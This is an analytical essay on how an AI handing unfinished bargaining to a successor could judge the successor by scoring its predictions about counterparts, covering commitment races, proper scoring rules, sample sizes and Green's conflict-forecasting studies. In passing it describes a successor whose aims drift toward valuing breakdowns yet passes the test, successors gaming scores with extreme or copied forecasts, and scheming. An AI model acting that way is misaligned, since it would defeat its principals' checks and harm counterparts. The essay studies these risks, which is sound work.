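# Accurate predictions about counterparts as evidence of a successor AI's bargaining judgment

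## The choice an AI faces when it leaves bargaining to a successor

Developers often replace AI systems, so a system that acts for someone over a long period may have to pass unfinished bargaining to a newer one. Bargaining here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects, as in DiGiovanni's June 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. An AI system in the middle of such a dispute (the predecessor) can fix its demands now or leave them to the system that replaces it (the successor). The other party to the negotiation, human or AI, is the counterpart.

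The predecessor could decide whether to let its successor bargain by having both systems predict what counterparts will do, scoring the predictions, and treating a better score for the successor as evidence that it would bargain better. How useful that evidence is depends on why the predecessor would hesitate to bargain for itself and what could go wrong if it hands the job over.

### Why early demands are dangerous

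A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can observe or verify. People make commitments with contracts, deposits and reputations, none of which bind them completely. AI systems may have better means. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of deploying a subagent bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. It also counts a change to a system's own values or decision procedure as a commitment. Abilities like these could do a lot of good. For example, two AIs that would each gain by betraying the other could each promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise, and each could verify the other's promise.

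They could also make conflict worse. In the Center's example, two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If only one does this and the other finds out in time, the other has to choose between 40% and a fight, and will probably take the 40%. So each has a reason to lock in its demand first. But verifying that the other has locked in a demand takes time, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down, because a demand it could drop would not have persuaded the other side to accept less.

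An obvious fix is to add an escape clause and demand 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. The Center doubts this would always help, because an AI may expect a counterpart who sees the clause to exploit it by demanding a great deal and waiting for the clause to take effect. The AI may therefore prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

The general pattern is a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may lock in incompatible demands. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences are prone to such races. They adapt to the commitments they already know about, which rewards anyone who commits before them. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless both do it at once. Well-meaning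 parties can end up in the same kind of conflict. Suppose two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet, each takes the other for a bully. Kokotajlo labelled his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and they are still supported by argument rather than observation.

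### What waiting buys, and what it costs

If the danger comes from committing in ignorance, the predecessor might do better by committing to less. In DiGiovanni's model, each side decides before bargaining what to commit to, when to commit, and how much to learn about the other side first. An agent may want to make a few partial commitments early and hold off on committing to a complete bargaining procedure until it has learned more, thought longer, or acquired better means of committing. Handing the remaining decisions to a successor is one of the partial commitments that DiGiovanni lists. Creating a successor can therefore either fix a demand, as in the 60% example, or leave it open for a system that will know more.

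Fixing choices early can also rule out options that nobody has thought of yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries in particular about losing safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. One candidate is for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal, a stand-in that it comes to care about so that anyone threatening it will target the stand-in and do less damage if they carry out the threat. To guard against misalignment, developers might reasonably impose a strict ban on their AI changing its values without human approval. But if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to give that approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

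Waiting has its own drawbacks. The counterpart may commit to high demands in the meantime. DiGiovanni describes a defence, which is to stop receiving news of the counterpart's commitments so that they can't have any influence, but adds that this is risky because the counterpart may do the same. Some deals also expire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers that each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, while the loser keeps 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds (logarithmic utility), it values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000. Both should strongly prefer that deal, but only while neither knows who will win. If a predecessor leaves everything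 to its successor, the counterpart may no longer have a reason to agree by the time the successor bargains.

Delegation is therefore worth its drawbacks only if the successor will choose better, which isn't guaranteed just because it comes later. The Center is unsure whether ordinary progress in capabilities will make models better at reasoning carefully about unfamiliar bargaining methods. Its researchers report, anecdotally, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of context.

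### Wiser, or only different

In a small example negotiation, two parties have 100 to divide. Our side demands either 50 or 60, and the counterpart accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get 0. If the counterpart would accept a demand for 50 with probability 0.9, that demand is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average. Demanding 60 is better on average only if the counterpart would accept it with probability above 45/60, or 0.75.

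Suppose the predecessor puts the chance that the counterpart accepts 60 at 0.6. Demanding 60 is then worth 36, less than the 45 it expects from demanding 50, so it would demand 50. Its successor demands 60. Perhaps the successor understands the counterpart better, puts acceptance at 0.8, and expects 48. Or perhaps it shares the predecessor's estimates but has come to value a breakdown, in which the counterpart gets nothing, as much as getting 40. A demand for 60 is then worth 36 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 to it, and a demand for 50 is worth 45 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. The predecessor sees the same demand either way, but it has good reason to defer only in the first case, and only if 0.8 is right.

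The better-informed successor has better bargaining judgment, meaning skill at choosing offers, demands, refusals and commitments that serve a given set of aims. The successor that likes breakdowns has undergone drift, a change of aims that the predecessor would not endorse on reflection. Some changes of aims are welcome, and so are not drift. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they consider moral arguments, if those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. A predecessor that accepted this argument would want its successor to change its mind about some things. A predecessor might also change its successor's aims on purpose by installing a surrogate goal.

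Judgment involves more than arithmetic with probabilities. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in a cognitive science journal, describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot settle, such as those where the situation lies far outside experience, the underlying process keeps changing, or nobody can list the possible outcomes. Hard bargaining can have all of these features. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold, and formal calculation, and these often conflict. For example, "split it evenly" and "never reward a threat" are both decent rules, but they conflict when a counterpart threatens to ruin everything unless it gets half.

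On this account a large part of wisdom is metacognition, or managing one's own reasoning, which includes noticing missing facts, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the answer is absurd. In the negotiation over 100, a wise successor might notice that its 0.8 came from experience with counterparts quite unlike this one, and trust it less. Johnson and colleagues hold that any evaluation of wisdom has to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. They observe that existing benchmarks of metacognition have concentrated on calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), which is narrower than wisdom and much easier to measure. Accuracy in predicting a counterpart is also narrower than wisdom and easier to measure.

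### From good predictions to good bargains

The predecessor has reason to look at the successor's predictions and not just at how well it bargains, partly because bargaining results are noisy. Even if 0.8 is exactly the right probability that the counterpart accepts a demand for 60, that demand leaves both sides with nothing one time in five. More importantly, a result is good or bad only relative to somebody's aims, whereas whether the counterpart accepted 60 is a fact that both systems can be asked to predict. The two systems may also differ in how well they predict. Game theorists often assume an equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's. DiGiovanni drops that assumption and does not suppose that bargainers start with well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments. If such beliefs can be wrong, one system can hold more accurate ones than another.

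Predictions also let a weaker system check a stronger one. The predecessor may be unable to follow the successor's argument for an unusual commitment, but it can write down a probability and wait for the outcome. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, proposes a forecasting test for much the same reason. The post asks when people could leave safety research and strategy to AIs, which would then build and defer to their own successors. The hope is that each generation makes the next one wiser and better aligned, though humans would struggle to verify the work. Forecasts are easier to verify, and making good ones may take some of the same strategic ability. In the suggested test, developers avoid training the AI directly on forecasting, then give it large resources and ask for its best forecasts. They watch whether it approaches the task sensibly, for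 instance by training a copy of itself to forecast. The post mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, in which an AI hides bad aims behind good behaviour.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a simpler check, in which people hold out training data from after 2020 and test whether the AI's forecasts are superhuman before deferring to it. In both proposals, people are deciding whether to trust an AI, and the forecasts need not be about anyone the AI will bargain with. No one appears to have published a proposal in which one AI system uses another's predictions about counterparts to help decide whether to leave its bargaining to that system, so the argument for such a test has to draw on related literatures.

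The inference has three links:

1. If the successor's predictions score well, it has a good model of the counterpart.
2. If it has a good model of the counterpart, it makes better bargaining choices.
3. If it makes better bargaining choices, those choices serve the predecessor's aims.

Each link can fail, and the negotiation over 100 is enough to show how.

A good score may be weak evidence of how well a successor predicts replies to demands our side has never made. Suppose our side has always demanded 50, so the record contains only replies to that demand. A successor could score well by predicting a 0.9 chance of acceptance every time, without knowing whether the counterpart would accept a demand for 60 with probability 0.6 or 0.8. The choice between demanding 50 and 60 depends on that probability.

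A good model of the counterpart may not improve the choice. If the true probability is 0.7, a successor that estimates 0.7 is more accurate than a predecessor that estimates 0.6, but both will demand 50 because both estimates are below the 0.75 threshold. Accuracy can also do harm if a counterpart, knowing that the successor will foresee its refusal, commits to refusing because it expects the successor to give way.

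The successor that values a breakdown at 40 began with the same predictions as its predecessor, so the two would have earned the same score. If it gets a more accurate model of the counterpart but still values a breakdown at 40, it will outscore the predecessor and pass the test. It will also be better at predicting which demands the counterpart will refuse, which will help it cause the breakdowns it values.

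## How predictions about a counterpart are scored

Before the predecessor can score anyone's predictions, it has to turn a negotiation into questions with definite answers. "Will they be reasonable?" won't do, because the two systems could argue about the answer forever. "Will the counterpart accept a demand for 60 by Friday?" is better, and each system can put a probability on it. A forecaster can ask about at least five things in this way, and they differ a lot in how easily anyone can check the answer:

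- Whether the counterpart accepts an offer. The reply settles this, usually within the same episode (one complete negotiation, from opening offer to agreement or breakdown).
- What it offers next. This is visible as soon as it arrives, but it is a number or a package of terms, so forecasters have to break it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next counteroffer will leave our side at least 45.
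- Whether it walks away. Our side can see a counterpart leave, but it may come back, since leaving is also a way to get a better offer. The question needs a deadline, for example no agreement and no further message within thirty days.
- Whether it breaches a deal. This resolves only if there is a deal, it may take years, and a counterpart that cheats has every reason to hide it. A missed payment is obvious. A secret breach of a limit on computing power may never come to light, in which case the record will wrongly show compliance.
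- What its reservation value is, meaning the worst deal it would accept. This normally stays hidden, because a party that revealed it would invite offers of exactly that much.

Outsiders rarely see most of the outcomes used to score predictions. Court judgments and failed treaties are public, but often only the two parties know how one replied to the other's offer. Our side can still score its predictions because it is one of those parties.

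The reservation value is harder to score, because replies put only loose limits on it. If a counterpart accepts 40 out of 100, its reservation value is presumably 40 or less. If it refuses 40, its reservation value might be 45, or it might be 20 and the counterpart is holding out for more. If the predecessor believes it is 45 and the successor believes it is 20, both predict a refusal and get the same score, but the predecessor would raise its offer and the successor would wait. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning each party a reservation value in advance. Outside the laboratory, forecasts of reservation values mostly go unscored, as do forecasts about offers that nobody makes.

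### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. If the successor gives a probability of 0.8 that the counterpart will accept, it scores 0.04 if the counterpart accepts and 0.64 if the counterpart refuses. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

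The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a counterpart a 0.8 probability of accepting an offer scores 0.22 if the counterpart accepts and 1.61 if it refuses.

Both are proper scoring rules. As Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define the term, a scoring rule is proper if the best report is the true distribution, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting something it does not believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, its expected score is

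q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also smallest at p = q. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 0.6 would expect a score of 0.48 from saying 0.6 and 0.40 from saying 1, so it would get the lowest expected score by claiming a certainty it didn't have.

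Properness matters here because the successor may be trying to get the job. But a proper score removes the reason to exaggerate only if the successor is trying to maximize its average score. If it only needs to beat the predecessor, losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little, so a successor that expects to fall just short may gamble on extreme forecasts. A language model's stated probabilities may also differ from what it represents internally, whatever the score rewards.

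The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events more heavily than the Brier score does, and some of the worst events in bargaining are rare. Suppose a counterpart breaches one deal in a hundred. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% gets 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse. Their expected logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.070, so the second forecaster does about 25% worse. If breach is a concern, the predecessor should probably use the logarithmic score. However, a single breach after a forecast of 0% gives an infinite logarithmic score, so testers would have to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

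Neither score depends on whether a mistake would have changed our side's offer. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to build a proper score from any decision. The scorer makes the choice that would be best if the reported probability were right, then scores the result. In the earlier negotiation over 100, the threshold for demanding 60 was 0.75. A forecast above 0.75 therefore scores 60 if the counterpart accepts and 0 if it refuses, while any forecast below 0.75 scores 45, the average value of demanding 50. Higher scores are better here. No one can expect to gain by misreporting under this rule, but it doesn't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 0.6 and 0.7.

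Which score to use depends on what the predecessor plans to hand over. If it is one known choice, the relevant score is the one built from that choice. A general score seems safer for a long series of choices that nobody can list yet and whose thresholds vary widely. The predecessor doesn't have to decide in advance, since Hullman and colleagues point out that testers can collect beliefs under one proper score and evaluate them under another without misreading them.

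### Calibrated without knowing anyone

Suppose half of all counterparts accept a certain offer with probability 0.9 and the other half accept it with probability 0.3, so 60% of offers succeed overall. A forecaster could learn this rate just by counting past acceptances, then predict 0.6 every time. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish the counterparts who are likely to accept from those who aren't.

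A second forecaster recognises which type it is facing and says 0.9 or 0.3 accordingly. It is perfectly calibrated too. The Brier score separates the two forecasters, and splitting the score into three parts shows why. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and find how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of the event in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate, and it is large when the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

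The forecaster who always says 0.6 has only one group, so resolution is zero and the expected score is 0.24. The forecaster who tells the types apart has two groups, each with a frequency 0.3 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and the expected score is 0.15. The table also includes a forecaster who tells the types apart but gives forecasts that are too extreme, 1 and 0.1.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
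|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 or 0.3, by type | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1 or 0.1, by type | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a system understands its counterparts. A predecessor that chose by calibration would be indifferent between the first two forecasters, and would prefer the forecaster who knows nothing about individual counterparts to the one who exaggerates. That would be a mistake, because exaggeration is easy to correct once there is a record, by reading the forecaster's 1 as 0.9 and its 0.1 as 0.3. A constant 0.6 can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't distinguish counterparts who will accept from those who won't.

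Even the forecaster who gives exactly the right probabilities scores 0.15 rather than zero, because counterparts of both types are somewhat unpredictable. So a raw score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is good. If every counterpart accepted with probability 0.95, a forecaster who knew only the base rate would score 0.0475.

### Comparing two forecasters

The largest body of experience with comparing forecasters comes from contests on general questions about world events, where the best AI systems now roughly match the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time that September, according to the Hindustan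 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Professionals still outscored a team of the ten best bots in the contest described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), but the margin was too small to distinguish from chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody has yet shown equal skill on conditional questions, such as whether a counterpart would accept if we demanded 60.

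These contests also show how a comparison can go wrong, for example because some questions are harder than others. The superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark, made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that their published score on questions drawn from prediction markets fell from 80.3 to 75.6 out of 100 between April and August 2026. Their forecasts and their margin over the market hadn't changed, but the benchmark's formula includes the average difficulty of the whole question pool, and the pool had become harder.

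Statistical corrections for difficulty help but are imperfect. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus estimates that when the market's score worsens by one unit, the average forecaster's worsens by only about two thirds of a unit, so the correction overstates the skill of forecasters who happen to get hard questions. The effect on the superforecasters' result was tiny. A predecessor can avoid this problem by having both systems forecast the same items.

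The predecessor and successor should also forecast at the same time. In Dominus's data, the Brier score of market prices improved from 0.0843 ten days before forecasts were due to 0.0767 on the due date. A negotiation can move much faster, since one message may reveal more about a counterpart than ten days of news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the ForecastBench parity claim because the claim compares AIs that keep improving with a human record frozen in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats. The same objection applies if the predecessor uses forecasts it logged months ago, so it should make new ones.

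Differences in information can matter even more. ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus found that including the price raised the typical run's score by about 16 points on the 100-point index, and that 29 of 30 runs improved. Even with the price, the models typically did worse than if they had copied it. If the successor has read a counterpart's recent messages and the predecessor hasn't, a better score for the successor may only show that the messages are useful. In that case, the predecessor could read the messages and continue to do the bargaining.

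The predecessor and successor need the same file on each counterpart. To also test which is better at finding information, the predecessor can give both the same tools and time. Neither should see the other's forecasts, because a successor that slightly adjusts the predecessor's number can look competent without much of its own model of the counterpart. Both also need an explanation of how the test works. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that faulted people's decisions made with help from AI predictions, and judged that only 10 had given participants enough information to identify the best decision.

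With those conditions in place, a skill score puts the comparison in one number:

skill = 1 − (successor's Brier score ÷ predecessor's Brier score).

A skill of 0 means no improvement over the predecessor, 1 means perfect forecasts, and a negative number means the successor is worse. If the predecessor always forecasts 0.6 and the successor tells the two types apart, the successor's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375. The base rate of past acceptances is a useful third forecaster, because the successor could beat the predecessor while both do worse than the base rate. This is plausible. Of the 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were given, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

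The skill score is a ratio of averages, and the predecessor can learn more by comparing the forecasts item by item, subtracting the successor's squared error from its own. Suppose the predecessor gives a 0.6 probability that the counterpart will accept, and the successor gives 0.9. If the counterpart accepts, the difference is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 in the successor's favour. If it refuses, the difference is 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. When the true probability is 0.9, the average difference is 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, which equals (0.6 − 0.9)², the predecessor's squared distance from the truth. The q(1 − q) term in the earlier formula cancels because it is the same for both forecasters, so the counterpart's unpredictability no longer affects the expected difference. It still affects the noise. One refusal cancels the gains from three acceptances, so the worse forecaster can easily come out ahead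 over a handful of items.

### Being right and reasoning well

A successor that wins this comparison was more accurate about these counterparts. Whether it also reasons better matters because the choices the predecessor is considering handing over may involve counterparts unlike any in the record. Accuracy is some evidence of good reasoning, but either can occur without the other. In an example about choices from Hullman and colleagues, someone who takes an umbrella because of a good forecast of rain hasn't chosen badly just because the day stays dry.

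Dorst, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), asks when calibration shows that a person's confidence was rational. Psychologists often test calibration with questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more people. Among 200 people who took such a test, average confidence was 75%, but only 45% of answers were correct. Many researchers infer from such results that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst argues that this inference depends on two conditions that studies rarely state.

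Dorst calls one of the two conditions Deference. If you learned that the evidence justified a person in being 80% confident, on average, in a set of answers, you would be 80% confident in each answer yourself. This fails if you know something the person doesn't, for instance that their geography teacher gave them an outdated textbook. The other condition is Independence. Once you know how much confidence the evidence justified, learning whether some answers were right shouldn't change your view of the rest.

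Outcomes are not independent in Dorst's example, where one coin is drawn from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tossed ten times. The rational forecast for each toss is 60% heads, but all ten tosses will come out the same way, so the forecaster is bound to look badly calibrated. Forecasts about a single counterpart can have the same problem. If the successor must predict ten replies in advance, and the counterpart follows a fixed policy that the successor doesn't know, the ten results provide little more evidence than one would.

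Failures of Deference can reverse the usual inference. In another of Dorst's examples, Calvin gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, and 70% of them are correct. Suppose you start by treating every level of justified average confidence from 60% to 99% as equally likely. If both conditions hold, your probability that Calvin was substantially overconfident (that the evidence justified less than 75%) should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if you also learn that the questions were tricky, so that even justified confidence would exceed accuracy by ten points, the same result should lower your probability from 37.5% to 22%, because Calvin did about as well as a rational person would have done on that test.

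Dorst concludes that calibration is an excellent guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. Dorst proposes working out how far a rational forecaster would stray from perfect calibration on the same test, then comparing people's calibration with that. This is much harder than drawing a calibration curve, and for bargaining it would require some idea of what the evidence about each counterpart supported.

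Comparing two systems on the same items removes only part of the difficulty. Tricky questions are tricky for both systems, but proper scores, like calibration, still depend on outcomes. Suppose that in past negotiations, counterparts who opened with a friendly message accepted 90% of the time. The successor uses this pattern and predicts a 0.9 chance of acceptance, while the predecessor doesn't use the message and predicts 0.6. In the next ten negotiations with friendly openings, five counterparts refuse. The successor's Brier score is 0.41 and the predecessor's is 0.26, where lower is better. If the 90% rate still held, only about one batch in 600 would have five or more refusals, so something has probably changed. Perhaps stubborn counterparts have learned to open with friendly messages. The predecessor was more accurate on this batch only because it had missed a real pattern that then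 stopped holding.

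## How many bargaining episodes the test needs

The worse forecaster can easily score better over a handful of forecasts, so the predecessor needs to know how many are enough. Let d be the successor's long-run average advantage in squared error per forecast, and let s be the standard deviation of the advantage across individual forecasts. Over n independent forecasts, the observed average typically differs from d by about s/√n, its standard error.

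Researchers usually choose a test that would find a difference between two equally accurate systems only 5% of the time. The observed average then has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The observed average has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below d, so d has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8s/√n and solving for n gives

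n = (2.8s/d)².

The value of s depends mostly on how much the two systems disagree. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives the variance of these paired differences for a contest between AI forecasters. If the forecasts are b and p and the true probability is q, the standard deviation s is 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). Suppose a counterpart will accept an offer with probability 0.5, the predecessor forecasts 0.65 and the successor forecasts 0.45. The successor's average advantage is 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02, and s is 0.2. The predecessor would need 784 independent forecasts like this one to detect the gap. If the gap were 0.05 and s were the same, it would need 126.

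Large differences in understanding take fewer forecasts to detect. The forecaster in the previous section who could tell two types of counterpart apart beat a constant forecast of 0.6 by 0.09, with s about 0.23, so 53 forecasts would be enough. But two capable systems reading the same file will probably differ by less. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation of 350 forecasts, three artificial forecasters who worked from the true probabilities beat the market price by only 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was statistically significant. The formula for s also implies that an item doesn't help if both systems give it the same probability, so the predecessor should look for questions on which they disagree.

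Scoring both systems on the same items already saves a lot of data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites work by Wang showing that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones. Since the predecessor has to choose one system or the other anyway, it could also accept a weaker standard, such as a 95% chance that the better system gets the better score. For a gap of 0.02, 271 independent forecasts are enough to meet that standard.

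### Twenty forecasts from one negotiation

A single negotiation can produce many forecasts, such as whether the counterpart will accept each of several offers, how soon it will reply, and whether it will walk away. But these outcomes often have a common cause, as in Dorst's coin example. If the counterpart has a secret rival offer and refuses everything, whichever of the two systems was more pessimistic will score better on every forecast.

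Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample size needed for independent observations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between observations within a cluster. Here the clusters are episodes, and r is the correlation between score differences within an episode.

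With 20 forecasts per episode and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The test therefore needs about 5,253 clustered forecasts instead of 784 independent ones, which takes 263 episodes. Asking more questions in each episode hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the predecessor would need 0.3 × 784, or about 235 episodes.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the number of episodes needed depends heavily on it. The table gives approximate numbers for other correlations, with 20 forecasts per episode and s = 0.2.

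| Correlation within an episode | Design effect | Episodes for a gap of 0.02 | Episodes for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 76 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 263 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 486 | 78 |

In trials of teaching programmes, the correlation is typically between 0.01 and 0.10. It could easily be higher in bargaining, because a single hidden fact about the counterpart can determine most of its replies. Medical researchers rarely have a good estimate of the correlation before a trial begins, according to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*. The predecessor would probably have to estimate it from its own first few dozen episodes.

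General forecasting contests have plenty of questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew its 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved prediction markets. Major bargains are much rarer. If the predecessor faced one a month, it would take almost 22 years to collect 263 episodes, and developers would have replaced both systems many times by then. After eight episodes, with 20 forecasts each and a correlation of 0.3, the test would have 80% power only for gaps of about 0.11 or more. That is larger than the advantage of knowing which of two types of counterpart one is facing. If the true gap were 0.02, the better system would score better only about 69% of the time.

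### 560 forecasts and eight outcomes

The best-known comparison of methods for predicting decisions in real conflicts has this problem. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether game theorists could predict what parties to a dispute would do. Green emailed 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 supplied forecasts. Each forecaster read a description of a real conflict, usually disguised, and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Students and other people without special expertise did the same using unaided judgement.

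Another group, mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each participant read one role and then the description of the dispute, met the others in character, and improvised until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. In the nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The group's decision counted as its forecast. Green later called this method simulated interaction.

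The original study covered six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had claimed they could predict, and dropped one in which the parties didn't interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

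| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Alltel's bid for CenturyTel, a telephone company | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
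| British Steel managers, over buying new plants | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

Game theorists did no better than students, and role-players did twice as well as either. (The students' average was 32% in Green's 2004 working paper, which counted three more of their forecasts.) Neither experience nor spending longer on the task helped the game theorists. When Green asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to guess each method's accuracy, their median guess was highest for game theorists, at 50%, compared with 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided novices. A predecessor could make the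 same mistake if it trusted a successor because the successor knew a lot of game theory.

The table contains 560 forecasts but only eight outcomes. The students' accuracy ranged from 5% to 64% across conflicts, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between forecasts about the same conflict. With that correlation, their 354 forecasts provide only as much evidence of how well students predict conflicts in general as about 40 independent forecasts would.

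The 2002 study shows what goes wrong when researchers ignore this. Across its six conflicts, game theorists were right 37% of the time and unaided judges 28%. Green counted every forecast as independent and found the difference statistically significant (P = 0.04). But nearly all of the advantage came from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Game theorists were right about that case 84% of the time, against 34% for unaided judges. On the other five conflicts, the averages were 28% and 27%.

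J. Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, pointed this out in a commentary published with the study, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He argued that Green had enough participants, since each drew on knowledge of many people's behavior, but that more conflicts would increase confidence in the results. Role-playing's advantage held up better than game theory's. When Armstrong excluded the drug company conflict and then left out each of the others in turn, role-players still made between 42% and 54% fewer errors than game theorists. But Armstrong wasn't neutral, since he and his colleagues had supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts, and he had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers.

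In the 2005 study, Green compared the methods conflict by conflict, so forecasts about the same conflict were not treated as independent. Role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If neither method were better, the chance of this would be one in 2⁸, or 0.004. This is strong evidence of a difference in these conflicts, but eight were enough to detect it only because it was huge. Eight conflicts are also too few to show which kinds of dispute suit which method, and Green acknowledged that nobody had shown them to be representative.

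The number of clear outcomes may be even lower than eight. Green asked five people to rate how well each listed option matched what had happened, and for three of the conflicts, most of the raters thought no option matched completely.

### Simulated bargains

Simulation is the obvious way to get more episodes. Two AI systems could watch thousands of simulated negotiations and predict every move. The designers could assign reservation values and include high-stakes commitments, which are rare in real negotiations.

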